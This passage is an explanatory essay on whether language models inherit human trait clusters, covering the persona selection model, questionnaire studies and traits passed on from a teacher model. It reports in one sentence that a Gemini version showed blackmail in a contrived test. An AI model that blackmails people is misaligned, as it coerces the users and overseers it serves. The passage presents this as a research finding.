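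The best reason to expect language models to resemble people is that they learn from human text. That text includes many descriptions of diligent people who meet deadlines and lazy people who don't, so models may learn which traits go together. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) discusses the persona selection model, a theory in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and further training selects the kind of assistant that best fits the training examples. Training a model to be persistent might therefore also give it other traits of persistent people.

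Han and colleagues found some support for this in questionnaires. After training to follow instructions, models that scored higher on conscientiousness also scored higher on self-regulation, and those that scored higher on neuroticism scored lower on it. This mostly matches the pattern in people. But a model could learn how people describe themselves without learning to behave as they do, and the models' answers mostly didn't predict their behaviour.

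An AI model can also get traits from another model. Engels and Nanda studied three unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini. They traced two of them, blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date, mainly to the "teacher" model that had written Gemini's training examples. Removing the relevant examples didn't stop the behaviours, but having a different teacher model write those examples did.

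Researchers could test how far human evidence applies by rewarding an agent for continuing after setbacks in programming tasks, then checking whether it also became tidier, more punctual and more careful with money in unrelated tasks. If it did, even though these traits had not helped it earn reward, the way the traits occur together in people would be a useful guide to how training changes an agent. If it changed only in ways that had helped with the programming, the training tasks would be a better guide than personality research.
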